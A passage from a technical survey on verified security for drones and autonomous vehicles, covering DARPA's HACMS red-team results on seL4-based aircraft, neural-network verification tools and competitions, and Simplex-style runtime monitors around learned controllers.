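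In the first phase, Boeing modelled the system in AADL and put seL4 underneath the mission computer's existing Linux system, which now ran in a virtual machine. The old processor lacked the features seL4 needs to run virtual machines, so Boeing replaced it with an Intel Core i7. This phase probably added little security by itself, because nearly all the mission software still shared one Linux system.

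In the second phase, Boeing divided that software, separating the flight-control code from the camera-control code, and rewrote part of it in Ivory. It also added the authentication component and the level manager. To avoid changing the ground station's software, the engineers placed a small program between the ground station and its radio to authenticate messages. The old camera and data-recording software stayed on Linux, but in two separate virtual machines. The helicopter flew with this version in July 2015.

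The third phase extended the work to the flight computer. Boeing had meanwhile moved its software to VxWorks, a commercial operating system, which doubled the code to about 40,000 lines. The engineers used Ivory to rewrite the outer control loop, which follows waypoints, and the input and output code. They kept the old C code for the inner loop, which stabilises the helicopter, because an attacker could reach it only through the rewritten code. The final demonstration flight took place on 9 February 2017.

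The flight computer ran VxWorks, which was unverified, because its PowerPC processor ruled out seL4. Cofer and colleagues considered this acceptable because the mission computer, running seL4, isolated the flight computer from the outside world. This made security depend heavily on the mission computer's kernel, but in 2017 seL4's proof for Intel-type processors was incomplete. The air team had proved that the detailed design matched the abstract specification, but the proof connecting the design to the C code still had gaps. The helicopter's kernel had therefore been designed for verification and shared much of its code with a verified version, but was not yet fully verified itself.

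Isolation also could not stop the helicopter's camera software from affecting its flight. In one mode, the helicopter circles the point where the camera is aimed, so the untrusted camera software can legitimately influence where it goes. Boeing added a geo-fence, a component that keeps the helicopter inside a set rectangle. The geo-fence rejects any uploaded route that would leave the rectangle. During flight, it also checks the helicopter's position and velocity, and if the helicopter is about to cross the boundary, makes it circle inside. This works even if the camera software is compromised, but the software could still send the helicopter to the wrong place within the rectangle.

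Engineers from Boeing's research division and defence business did most of this work, and Galois helped with the authentication component and the level manager. The Boeing engineers reported that rebuilding the whole system could take more than 20 minutes, and that it was hard to trace a fault back through several layers of generated code to its source. Cofer and colleagues take Boeing's part in the project as evidence that developers of military systems can use these methods, although the tools' inventors were available to help throughout.

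## What attackers achieved against the HACMS vehicles

DARPA hired a Red Team to attack the HACMS vehicles at the start of the programme and again after each of its three 18-month phases. Draper Laboratory led the team, Assured Information Security carried out most of the attacks, and Oxford University helped build tools for analysing the vehicles' code. In *The Fracture Project* (2017), Draper Laboratory said the rebuilt vehicles had "an unprecedented level of security against many important classes of attack", but added that vulnerabilities remained.

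### Assessments on the ground

The team that attacked the HACMS vehicles had more help than most real attackers get. Fisher reports in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that the attackers had the designs and source code and took part in design meetings. According to Draper Laboratory, the team guessed where developers might have taken shortcuts to save time, took the software apart, and wrote a test for each suspected weakness.

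The original vehicles were easy targets. Cofer and colleagues report that the Red Team compromised the helicopter within an hour because of configuration mistakes and memory errors involving third-party components. The quadcopter's radio link was unencrypted, so the attackers could hijack it. DARPA's *HACMS* describes how the attackers moved from the helicopter's mission computer to its flight computer and took control of the entire system.

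Rockwell Collins reports that Boeing added the helicopter's authentication component in the redesign partly because of these first tests. The tests also showed that any number of ground stations could request the helicopter's data, so enough requests could have used up its radio link's capacity.

After the first phase, the Red Team concentrated on remote attacks. In later phases it could also start from less critical software on board. DARPA says the attackers had six weeks to break into the rebuilt helicopter and, when they failed, received access to the partition running the camera software. Fisher says the attackers had root access (full administrative control) in such partitions and could run their own programs there. They still could not disrupt the rebuilt vehicles. Cofer and colleagues report that the assessments found no exploitable vulnerability in the rebuilt parts of either aircraft.

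The Red Team did find other problems. Draper Laboratory mentions "many additional vulnerabilities" that the developers removed between the first tests and the final delivery. Its analysis of code written in Ivory also covered a replay attack, in which someone records a valid message and sends it again later. Team members had found this attack by hand, then showed that their tools could find it too. A memory-safe language does not prevent such attacks, because the program handles the old message exactly as it would a new one.

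### The helicopter flights of February 2017

Cofer and colleagues describe two attacks on the helicopter in flight. The first came from a compromised device in the USB port, which normally holds a drive for recording flight data. McKenna (2017), in *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack*, quotes Darren Cofer of Rockwell Collins on the attack's effect on the old design. A virus infected the data-recording software, spread to the camera-control software and stowed the camera. Without the camera for guidance, the helicopter had to abandon its mission. In the new design, the virus did not spread beyond the data recorder.

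seL4's isolation explains only part of this result. The recorder and the camera software ran in separate virtual machines, but Rockwell Collins notes that the design included a channel between them. An attacker can use a permitted channel to send data that the receiving program mishandles, and both programs were largely old, unverified code. The virus in the demonstration did not reach the other virtual machine, but no theorem showed that a different virus would also fail.

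The second attack started in the camera software itself, as if a supplier had planted malicious code there. The code tried to change the helicopter's waypoints and send it into airspace that was off limits for the purposes of the test. This failed too. However, the camera-guided mode still let this software influence the helicopter's flight without breaking any rule. In the final design, an attacker who controlled that software faced these limits:

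| Attempt | Result |
|---|---|
| Change the stored route or the flight software's memory | Blocked by the separation between partitions |
| Choose the point that the helicopter circles in camera-guided mode | Possible inside the geo-fence |
| Stow or disable the camera | Possible, and it ends camera-guided flight |

The geo-fence was the main automatic protection against false guidance from the camera, but it was two-dimensional and did not limit altitude. Draper Laboratory lists a geo-fence violation on an unnamed "air platform" among the problems that remained at the end of the programme. Rockwell Collins describes a geo-fence on the helicopter. If that was the one the Red Team defeated, compromised camera software might have been able to send the helicopter outside its permitted area.

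Two test pilots were on board. DARPA (2025) presents this as a sign of confidence in the software, writing that the HACMS team was "willing to risk the lives of those two pilots". This overstates the risk, because a safety pilot could switch off the autonomous system at any time. Rockwell Collins says this kept the flight safe regardless of changes to the mission software.

The engineers left out one test that they considered too dangerous. It involved Boeing's new software for detecting whether the helicopter was on the ground. If such software wrongly reports a landing during flight, the flight computer switches to weaker control settings, and the helicopter can become unstable. Boeing ran the test in a simulator, where the simulated helicopter could lose control. The new software, which never flew, correctly handled a simulated attack that caused an arithmetic error.

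### The quadcopter in 2017 and at DEF CON

In April 2017 the air team demonstrated an attack on two versions of the quadcopter's software. In both, the attackers used the Wi-Fi link to get into the Linux virtual machine that ran the camera. The unverified version had a flaw that let them reach memory outside the virtual machine, where they replaced the encryption keys. This cut off the real ground station, and the attackers landed the quadcopter in "hostile territory".

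In the verified version, the attackers saw only blank memory where the keys should have been. They then overloaded the virtual machine until it crashed, which also stopped the camera software. The quadcopter continued to respond to its ground station, and the operator restarted the virtual machine within seconds.

On 6 August 2021 DARPA took the quadcopter to DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, and for the first time invited anyone to attack it. Air Force Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo* cites DARPA's programme manager, Ray Richards, as saying that nobody succeeded. Participants could do whatever they liked to the camera software, but DARPA had disabled the quadcopter's ability to fly. Gernot Heiser (2021) announced that seL4 had "defeated the hackers comprehensively". That seems too strong unless we know roughly how many skilled people tried and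 for how long. The Red Team's weeks of work with full access to the designs are much better evidence.

### What still went wrong

Draper Laboratory sorts the problems that remained in 2017 into three groups.

**Specification weaknesses** include the geo-fence violation and a way to make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles because its designers had modelled its braking badly. A vehicle travelling at speed v and slowing at a constant rate a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. Suppose the designers assume a = 6 m/s². A vehicle travelling at 10 m/s should then stop in about 8.3 metres, and they can prove that braking 9 metres before an obstacle is enough. If the true rate is 3 m/s², the vehicle needs about 16.7 metres and hits the obstacle, even though the proof is valid under the assumed rate. An attacker who knows this only has to create a situation in which the vehicle must brake for an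 obstacle, without breaking into any software.

**Communication weaknesses** remained because DARPA's programme had put much of communications security out of scope early on. Draper Laboratory calls this result unsurprising.

**Toolchain misuse** means that developers believed a tool gave them a guarantee it did not. Draper Laboratory found that non-experts could not always tell what each tool's proofs covered. This is a serious problem for a method intended for use by people other than its inventors, because a false sense of security may lead developers to drop other protections.

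### Proved, or only unbroken?

Cofer and colleagues quote the Red Team's conclusion that the vehicles were "resilient against most forms of attack". The Red Team also reported no memory corruption, arithmetic faults or isolation failures in the verified components it assessed in the last phase. These findings do not rule out success by other forms of attack, other kinds of failure, or faults in other components.

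Others made much broader claims. Air Force Magazine called the quadcopter's software "unhackable". DARPA wrote that the attackers on the helicopter were "mathematically guaranteed to remain stuck in that partition" and that the system "has yet to be successfully hacked". At the briefing that McKenna covered, Cofer said the team had "proofs of correctness" that its systems had no vulnerabilities an attacker could exploit.

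No such proof existed for either aircraft as a whole. The device drivers were unverified, and the proofs about both aircraft's kernels still had gaps. Fisher lists memory safety among the system-wide properties researchers proved, but nobody had completed a proof of memory safety for the C code generated from Ivory.

The Red Team failed to break out of the helicopter's camera partition, though no mathematical proof guaranteed that a breakout was impossible. The partition's kernel was closely related to a verified one, which is a good reason to expect it to be strong, but an undiscovered bug could have existed where its correctness proof had a gap. The claim that nobody has hacked the system also depends on what counts as hacking. The geo-fence and braking attacks show that someone can make a vehicle do harm without taking over its computers.

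### How much of the improvement came from proof?

The improvement from a helicopter that lasted less than an hour to one that withstood six weeks of attack is impressive, but the tests cannot show how much of it came from proof. The developers also added authentication, divided the software into partitions, rewrote much of it in a safer language and replaced the helicopter's mission processor. They had years of advice from the people who would later attack the result. HACMS had no comparison vehicle that equally skilled engineers had rebuilt with the best conventional methods, such as an unverified but well-tested kernel.

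The April 2017 demonstration comes closest to a controlled comparison, because both versions of the quadcopter ran the camera software in a virtual machine. However, the unverified version had a known isolation flaw, so the demonstration shows how much damage such a flaw can do, but not how likely a good unverified kernel is to have one.

The number of vehicles was also small, so the results are very weak evidence of how secure the next one would be. Even if the Red Team could take over 78% of all vehicles rebuilt in this way, and the two aircraft were a random sample of them, the chance that both would survive is (1 − 0.78)², or about one in twenty.

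Memory errors helped the Red Team take over the original helicopter, but it found none in the verified components at the end of the program. The remaining problems involved wrong specifications, excluded parts of the system and misunderstood guarantees, which correctness proofs are not designed to prevent. This is consistent with the methods having worked where the developers applied them, although Ivory's restrictions could explain the absence of some memory errors without any proof about seL4.

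### Harm through valid commands

The air team had decided that an authorised user may issue any command, including a destructive one. Amorim, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks*, examine what this leaves open to an attacker who controls the ground station. In a stealthy attack, every command is authentic and correctly formed, but its effect is harmful. They give three examples involving MAVLink, a protocol with over 300 commands that many drones use:

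- The attacker opens the drone's parachute while it is climbing. The autopilot's documentation forbids this, but the software does not check.
- The attacker changes a flight-control setting to a value within its permitted range that is dangerous in combination with other settings.
- The attacker announces one number of waypoints and sends another, so that leftover waypoints can disrupt a later mission.

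The defence adds a runtime monitor, a small program that checks each command against a set of rules before the autopilot receives it. One rule allows the parachute to open only if the drone is not gaining altitude. seL4 keeps the drone's network software separate from the monitor and the autopilot, so that an attacker who has broken into the network software cannot bypass the monitor.

Amorim and colleagues tested the design in simulation with two popular autopilots, and the monitor detected all three attacks. The average message delay rose from 3.4 to 4.1 milliseconds for one autopilot and from 1.0 to 6.9 milliseconds for the other. They considered both increases acceptable. Because they sent the harmful messages straight to the monitor, the detection test did not show whether an attacker could get past the isolation.

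The monitor also needs the right rules. As an example, they suggest limiting how fast a drone may tilt, n, by the rule

n ≤ (m₁p) × (m₂r) × (m₃f),

where p, r and f are other flight-control settings and the m's are adjustable weights. But the crash they want to prevent happened when p and f were high, and with positive weights this rule allows a higher n as p and f increase. The default value of f on the autopilot in question is 0, in which case the rule allows no tilting at all. Engineers would notice the second mistake at once. They might miss the first, and a perfectly verified monitor would then enforce the wrong rule.

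Even a sensible rule can block a useful action. Amorim and colleagues point out that a skilled operator might deliberately open a parachute at a forbidden moment to avoid a head-on crash.

### Later programmes

According to Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM*, DARPA chose HACMS in December 2023 as its most influential programme from ten years earlier. By then DARPA had continued the work in Cyber Assured Systems Engineering (CASE), which developed tools for designing resistance to cyber-attack into a system from the start. Another programme, PROVERS, aims to make formal methods usable by ordinary software developers.

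DARPA's *Accelerating cyber resilience* (2025) announced in June that the US Air Force would apply such tools to the existing code of the MQ-9 Reaper, a large military drone made by General Atomics. Testing a typical software upgrade for an older weapon system can take 12 to 18 months. The project is supposed to shorten this by doing some of the checking earlier, and to measure the time, money and expertise that the methods require. The announcement describes plans for a project of about 24 months and does not report results.

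INSPECTA, a team in PROVERS, has published an early result in *Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System* (Cofer, 2025). The team ran RapidEdge, software that controls groups of drones, in a Linux virtual machine on seL4 without having to modify it. An operator gives RapidEdge a goal, and it divides the work between the drones, plans each one's actions and sends guidance commands, such as airspeed and bank angle, to its autopilot. The team tested RapidEdge on a real processor board connected to simulated aircraft. It completed a surveillance mission with several drones and behaved as it had in an earlier flight demonstration.

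Two of RapidEdge's applications did not fit on a single processor core. They ran outside seL4, on the simulation computers, because seL4's support for one kernel per core was unfinished. The demonstration tested whether the software still worked and did not include an attack. Cofer lists moving to flight hardware, adding firewalls and monitoring the software's behaviour as future steps.

The monitor may be the most important of these. seL4 can limit what RapidEdge can access, but RapidEdge must be able to send guidance commands to do its job. If an attacker takes over the virtual machine, or the planning software makes a bad decision, the kernel will deliver the resulting commands to the autopilot as designed.

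## What can be proved about a learned component

Suppose a drone has a neural network that estimates the distance to the nearest obstacle from camera images. A power line is 8 metres ahead, but the network outputs 40 metres. seL4 delivers this number to the route planner intact and on time. The planner, which may have its own correctness proof, keeps the drone flying straight, and the drone hits the line. Every theorem about the kernel still holds, because none of them covers the accuracy of the network's estimates.

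A learned component is a part whose behaviour comes from training on data and not from written rules. It can fail in three ways, and isolation does not help equally with all of them:

| Failure | Example | What isolation does |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker exploits the code beneath the network | A malformed image overflows a buffer in the image decoder | Keeps the attacker out of other components |
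| The input is manipulated or unfamiliar | Someone paints a misleading pattern on a wall, or the drone meets a type of fog that was not in its training data | Limits which components the wrong output can reach |
| The trained objective is wrong | Training penalises the average error over all pixels, and wires cover so few pixels that a network can miss them and still score well | Limits which components the wrong output can reach |

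If a learned component errs because it misreads a painted wall or pursues a badly chosen objective, every program still stays within its authority, so the kernel has nothing to block.

The HACMS quadcopter avoided this problem because its vision software could not affect its flight. If the software drew a rectangle around the wrong object, the quadcopter flew as before. A vehicle that steers by the output of a vision network cannot have this protection, so its designers need either a theorem about the network itself or some way to override a bad output.

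### The missing specification

In the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), specifications of networks have the same form as the Hoare triples in seL4's proof, with a precondition P on the input x and a postcondition Q on the output f(x). For a pedestrian detector, P would have to be "x shows a pedestrian". But x is a list of pixel values, and nobody knows how to define a pedestrian in terms of them.

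Defining a pedestrian as something with legs, arms, a torso and a head does not give an exact specification, because someone would then have to define a leg. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) calls this the grounding problem. That problem does not arise in a toy example from *CAMUS* (2019), where the images are black and white, an obstacle is by definition a white pixel, and the network must order a change of direction whenever any pixel in the bottom half is white. But a programmer could write that exact rule in a few lines without a network. People train networks for perception largely because they cannot write down the rule.

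One proposal is to use another network as the specification. In an example from *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), engineers train a second network to recognise stop signs and then verify the driving network against its output. The second network provides a precise definition of a stop sign, which engineers cannot write by hand, but that definition may be wrong. If both networks learned from similar photographs, they may miss the same dirty sign, and the theorem would still hold.

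Even the set of possible inputs is hard to specify. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019) reports that if the specification allows every combination of pixel values, the verifier always produces counterexamples that experts reject, such as images without texture. To exclude them, someone would have to define what counts as a realistic image.

A partial solution is to put an image generator in front of the network. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a generator that turns five numbers into a picture of a vehicle on the road ahead. One number is the vehicle's distance and the other four control the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the picture, and the verifier tries to prove that the estimate is close to the distance given to the generator.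 This is a meaningful property, but the proof covers only pictures the generator can produce.

### Properties that people can state

The most common substitute for a specification of perception is local robustness. Let x* be a particular image, let f₁(x), …, fₘ(x) be the scores that a network gives to m classes, and let c be the class with the highest score for x*. The network is locally robust at x* with radius ε if:

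for every x such that |xᵢ − x*ᵢ| ≤ ε for all i, f_c(x) ≥ f_j(x) for every class j.

In words, no change of at most ε in each pixel value can make another class score higher than c. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, so ε = 1/255 lets each value move up or down by one step. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so up to 3³⁰⁷², or about 10¹⁴⁶⁵, images lie within that radius. That is too many to test, even though a person could hardly tell them apart.

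Local robustness is defined without reference to the correct class. If a network classifies an image of a pedestrian as a lamp post, local robustness means that it will also classify every nearly identical image as a lamp post.

Engineers can state much more useful rules for a controller whose inputs are a few physical quantities. For example, a collision-avoidance network must never advise the pilot to stay on course if another aircraft is close and directly ahead. "Close" and "directly ahead" are ranges of distances and angles, so P and Q are easy to write.

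A rule about one output doesn't show that the vehicle stays safe over time, because each output changes the next input. Closed-loop reachability deals with this by combining the network f with a model g of the vehicle. If the vehicle is in state s, its next state is g(s, f(s)). The verifier starts from a set of possible states and calculates a set that contains every possible next state, then repeats this for as many steps as required. The vehicle is safe for that period if none of the sets contains an unsafe state.

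Suppose a drone is between 20 and 21 metres from a wall, and the verifier has proved that the network will output an approach speed between 2 and 3 metres per second. After one second, the drone is between 17 and 19 metres from the wall, a range twice as wide as before. After more steps, the range may include the wall, even if the real drone would always stop in time.

Another approach is to prove that a controller is stable, which roughly means that some measure of the vehicle's distance from its target state keeps falling. One VNN-COMP benchmark does this for a simulated quadrotor. It uses a small trained network to approximate the quadrotor's equations of motion, so the result depends on how accurate the approximation is. The HACMS ground vehicle that braked too late had a similar weakness.

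### How verifiers search for a proof

In many networks, each node calculates a weighted sum z of the values in the previous layer and outputs ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which is z if z is positive (the node is active) and 0 if z is negative (the node is inactive). Once the verifier assumes one of these cases for every node, the network becomes a linear function, and a standard method called linear programming can determine whether any input that fits those cases satisfies P but violates Q.

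n nodes have up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 nodes. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) shows that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for all networks.

Reluplex, a program by Katz and colleagues, avoids most of the cases by postponing the choice between them. It treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables, which may temporarily be inconsistent, and repairs the inconsistencies one at a time. It splits a node into its two cases only after five attempts at repair. It also keeps narrowing the range of each variable, and a node whose sum must be positive needs no split. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about 10% of the nodes settled all the others.

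A much faster method is to calculate an interval for each node, layer by layer. The intervals always contain the true values, but they can be far too wide. Suppose x is between 0 and 1 and the network outputs ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), using two nodes with the same input. Each node's interval is [0, 1], so interval arithmetic gives [0 − 1, 1 − 0] = [−1, 1] for the difference, although the true answer is always 0. Interval arithmetic does not track that both nodes depend on the same x, and in a deep network the extra width accumulates from layer to layer.

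Linear bounds keep that dependence by placing each node's value between two linear functions of x. When x is between 0 and 1, ReLU(x) is simply x, so the difference is x − x = 0. The problem is harder when x is between −1 and 1, because the function bends at 0. In that range:

x/2 ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2.

The difference is therefore at most (x + 1)/2 − x/2 = 1/2, and by the same argument at least −1/2. These bounds are twice as tight as the interval [−1, 1], but still not exact. The lower line could have had any slope between 0 and 1, and a slope of 0 or 1 would have given bounds no tighter than [−1, 1], so some verifiers search for the slopes that give the tightest bounds.

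Branch-and-bound removes the remaining error. The verifier splits the range of x at 0 and bounds each half separately. Between −1 and 0 both nodes output 0, and between 0 and 1 both output x, so the difference is 0 in both halves. In a large network the verifier keeps splitting wherever the bounds are too loose to prove Q, until it has proved Q for every piece, found a counterexample or run out of time. This method now dominates in large part because graphics processors can bound many pieces at once.

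### From ACAS Xu to VNN-COMP

Reluplex's main test was a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An earlier design looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was a concern for certified aircraft hardware. The developers explored replacing the table with 45 networks of 300 ReLU nodes each, which together take up less than 3 megabytes. The inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. The outputs are scores for five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side.

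Certification had previously relied partly on 1.5 million simulated encounters, which cannot rule out a bad output between the tested points. Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, some on many networks and others on only one. They proved that 42 networks never advise "clear of conflict" in two types of encounter with an aircraft directly ahead. Reluplex took almost 110 hours to prove another property, about distant and slower aircraft, for 41 networks, and it timed out on the other four.

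Two properties were false. One network could give advice other than "clear of conflict" or "weak left" in a situation where only those two should have been possible. Thirty-five networks violated the other property, that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft is far away and slow. The networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advice, and Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour was later judged acceptable, which means the error in this case was in the requirement.

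In the 2026 competition, three tools each settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems with a limit of about two minutes per problem. The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses linear bounds with branch-and-bound. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. Its results on some of the benchmarks were:

| Benchmark | Parameters in each network | Proved | Counterexample found | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
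| Quadrotor stability | 275 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16 photographs | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters does not reliably predict how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its problems allow only one pixel to change. The transformers are tiny. Their designers had reduced them to two or three layers, which left them with an accuracy of about 60%. They are still hard to verify because they contain more kinds of nonlinear operation than ReLU networks, and because the designers removed the images that a simple method could verify. Because of this selection, the 94% is also weak evidence of how often a verifier would succeed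 on an ordinary network.

The traffic-sign results are the most worrying for vehicles. The best of these networks was 96% accurate on German signs, but in 36 of 45 problems α,β-CROWN found a small change to the image that altered the classification. No tool proved robustness for any of the 45 problems.

Training a network to be easier to verify makes it less accurate. One network for classifying small photographs was 84% accurate, and the verifier α,β-CROWN proved it correct and robust for 66% of the test images at ε = 2/255. A network of the same design trained for ε = 8/255 was 57% accurate, with proofs for 35% of the images. A wider version of the first network was slightly more accurate, but the verifier ran out of time on 14% of the images, even with more than 16 minutes for each.

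Verifiers cannot yet handle full-sized perception systems. The competition's object detector is a version of YOLO, a widely used design, but a much smaller network replaces most of the original and the images are only 52 by 52 pixels. The competition's text benchmark covers tasks such as detecting when someone asks a chatbot whether it is human. A language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, which a classifier of about 4,000 parameters then reads. The verifier examines only the classifier, so the proof does not cover the language model. Even for this small classifier, 662 of the 1,080 properties were false.

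### Can the verifier be wrong?

seL4's proofs pass through Isabelle's small trusted core, but most network verifiers are large programs that ask users to trust their answers. Ladner and colleagues deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and award 10 for a correct one. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, nevertheless gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN gave one. The organisers hope eventually to require tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second and received no penalties. This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than a checked proof.

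Verification tools can also make mistakes that go unnoticed. ACT, another tool, reported that it had proved all 200 of the transformer properties, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. The organisers can reject such a result only if someone finds a counterexample, and the benchmark's designers had removed the images for which they could find one. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, so its perfect score here is somewhat suspect.

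The network that runs also differs from the one in the theorem, because most verifiers reason about exact real numbers, while computers round. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 when calculated from left to right, because 2²⁴ + 1 has no exact representation and rounds to 2²⁴. In 64-bit arithmetic, the answer is 1. The result can also depend on the order of operations, since 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1 at either precision.

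In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) used such errors to find inputs for which a verifier's results about an existing network were wrong. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built the calculation above into a network for recognising handwritten digits, where its result, 0 or 1, switched a back door on or off. The network was 98% accurate in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.1% accurate in 32-bit arithmetic. None of the eight verifiers they tested reliably detected the back door.

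They also built networks whose behavior changed with the order in which the computer added numbers. That order can depend on the processor, the software library and even how many images the network handles at once. One network was 0.1% accurate when a graphics processor handled images one at a time and 98% accurate when it handled ten at a time. The verifiers caught that back door. All of them missed a harder version, but it did not activate in any of the environments tested.

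These attacks require someone to tamper with the network before verification, so they matter most when a vehicle's maker buys a network from a supplier. Szász and colleagues point out that interval bounds hold for the running network if the verifier uses exactly the same order of operations, precision and rounding as that network. Matching these should be easier on a vehicle with one fixed processor than in a data centre. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses the same gap for guarantees based on how quickly a network's output can change with its input.

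### Are these proofs worth having?

ACAS Xu makes the best case for proofs about learned components. Its inputs have a physical meaning, a pilot would recognise its rules, and a proof covers every encounter in a given range. A failed proof is also useful, because the counterexample gives engineers a specific input on which the network breaks a rule before anyone flies it. Such a proof can also join a chain of proofs, like the one from the drone's position estimator to its route planner, because the input condition P can allow for a known sensor error.

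The case against such proofs is much stronger for perception. Local robustness covers only tiny changes to images already collected, while a moving vehicle constantly meets new ones. One VNN-COMP benchmark includes camera movements of a hundredth of a millimetre, which a drone flying at 10 metres per second covers in a millionth of a second. An attacker can also use paint to make changes larger than ε, the largest change the proof covers. Accepting a less accurate network to prove more about it may cause more mistakes in ordinary conditions than the proof prevents under attack.

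Local robustness is a reasonable test for one kind of fragility, but very weak evidence that a detector detects pedestrians. For the drone in the opening example, a verifier might prove that the network estimates a distance of about 40 metres for every slightly altered image of the power line, even though the line is 8 metres away.

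## Verified monitors around learned controllers

Nobody can yet prove that a large vision network estimates distances correctly, but engineers can limit what a vehicle does with a network's commands. In the Simplex architecture, a small program checks each command from an unverified controller, and a simpler controller takes over when the command could lead to an accident. *GURU* (2026) credits the design to a 2001 paper by Sha. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), it was originally a way to test new controllers on safety-critical machines and to update control software while a machine was running.

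### The condition for safety

A Simplex system has three parts. The learned controller produces commands and does not need to be verified. The fallback is a simple, trusted controller, such as one that only brakes. The runtime monitor either passes on the learned controller's command or switches to the fallback.

It isn't enough for the monitor to check that the vehicle is safe now. A car that is one metre from a wall and moving at 10 metres per second has not hit anything yet, but no controller can save it. The designers therefore choose a set S of recoverable states and prove three things:

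1. No state in S is an accident.
2. If the vehicle is in S and the fallback takes over, the vehicle stays in S.
3. If the monitor passes on a command, the vehicle stays in S at least until the monitor's next check.

A vehicle that starts in S never leaves it, because both of the monitor's options keep it there until the next check. From every state the monitor permits, the fallback can still keep the vehicle safe.

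This argument does not depend on how the learned controller chooses its commands, so developers should be able to retrain the network without repeating the proof. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) describes this separation as the main attraction of the design, but warns that a widely used way of certifying such systems violates it. The separation could fail, for example, if engineers estimate a monitor's failure rate from test flights with one network, and the next network steers the vehicle into situations where the monitor fails more often.

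### Braking for an obstacle

Suppose a vehicle is moving at speed v towards a stationary obstacle at distance d. Its brakes slow it at a rate b, the learned controller can accelerate at up to A, and the monitor runs every ε seconds. Stopping takes a distance of v²/(2b), so S is the set of states in which

d ≥ v²/(2b).

Braking keeps the vehicle in S, because the distance to the obstacle and the distance needed to stop shrink at the same rate. Before permitting acceleration, the monitor has to calculate one cycle ahead. In ε seconds of full acceleration the vehicle covers εv + Aε²/2 and reaches a speed of v + Aε, from which it needs (v + Aε)²/(2b) to stop. Adding the two distances and expanding the square gives the rule that the monitor may permit acceleration only if

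d ≥ v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv).

For v = 10 m/s, A = 2 m/s², b = 5 m/s² and ε = 0.1 s, the first term is 10 metres and the second is 1.4 × 1.01, or 1.41 metres. The monitor may therefore allow acceleration only if the obstacle is at least 11.41 metres away. A monitor that started braking at 10 metres, the stopping distance at the current speed, would be unsafe. If it allowed acceleration at 10.5 metres, the vehicle would be 9.49 metres from the obstacle at the next check and would need 10.40 metres to stop.

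Now suppose the sensor overstates the distance by 2 metres. The obstacle is 9.41 metres away, but the sensor reports 11.41, so the monitor permits acceleration. One cycle later the vehicle needs 10.40 metres to stop but has only 8.40. Even if it brakes fully from then on, it is 2 metres short and hits the obstacle at √(2 × 5 × 2), or about 4.5 m/s. The proof is valid, but it assumes that d is the true distance, which is false in this case.

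If the engineers know that the error never exceeds 2 metres, they can add 2 metres to the threshold, making it 13.41 metres. This doesn't work for the drone in the previous section, whose network placed a power line 32 metres too far away. A 32-metre margin would have covered that error, but nobody had proved that the next one would be no larger.

### What a verified kernel adds

The braking proof also assumes that the monitor runs unchanged and on time, and that the motors obey nothing else. If the learned controller shares a computer with the monitor, an attacker who exploits a bug in the network's supporting software could break any of these assumptions. seL4 can protect the monitor from most such attacks:

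| Attack from the learned part | Protection in seL4 | What the protection depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass the monitor and command the motors directly | Only the monitor has a capability to the motor driver, and authority confinement prevents the learned part from obtaining one | Capabilities that match the design when the system starts |
| Alter the monitor, the fallback or their sensor readings | Integrity | No access to memory through an unverified device driver |
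| Starve the monitor of processor time | A fixed schedule of domains, or the time budgets of the mixed-criticality configuration | A separate calculation of the longest possible delay |

Confidentiality is unnecessary here, because it does no harm if the learned part can read the monitor's data.

The weakest point is that the monitor can be starved of processor time. If the monitor in the braking example misses one check, the vehicle accelerates for 0.2 seconds instead of 0.1 and needs 12.86 metres to stop. With only 11.41 metres available, it is 1.44 metres short and hits the obstacle at about 3.8 m/s. seL4's proofs set no limit on how long a system call takes, so designers have to establish ε by other means. Time budgets are more flexible than fixed schedules, but designers who use them still give up the integrity proof.

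Large networks usually run on graphics processors, which access memory directly, so their drivers would need verification too. Putting the monitor on a separate computer can avoid this problem. Ancel (2024) used a related principle in drone flight tests at NASA, where the runtime assurance software ran independently of the unassured autopilot.

### VeriPhy

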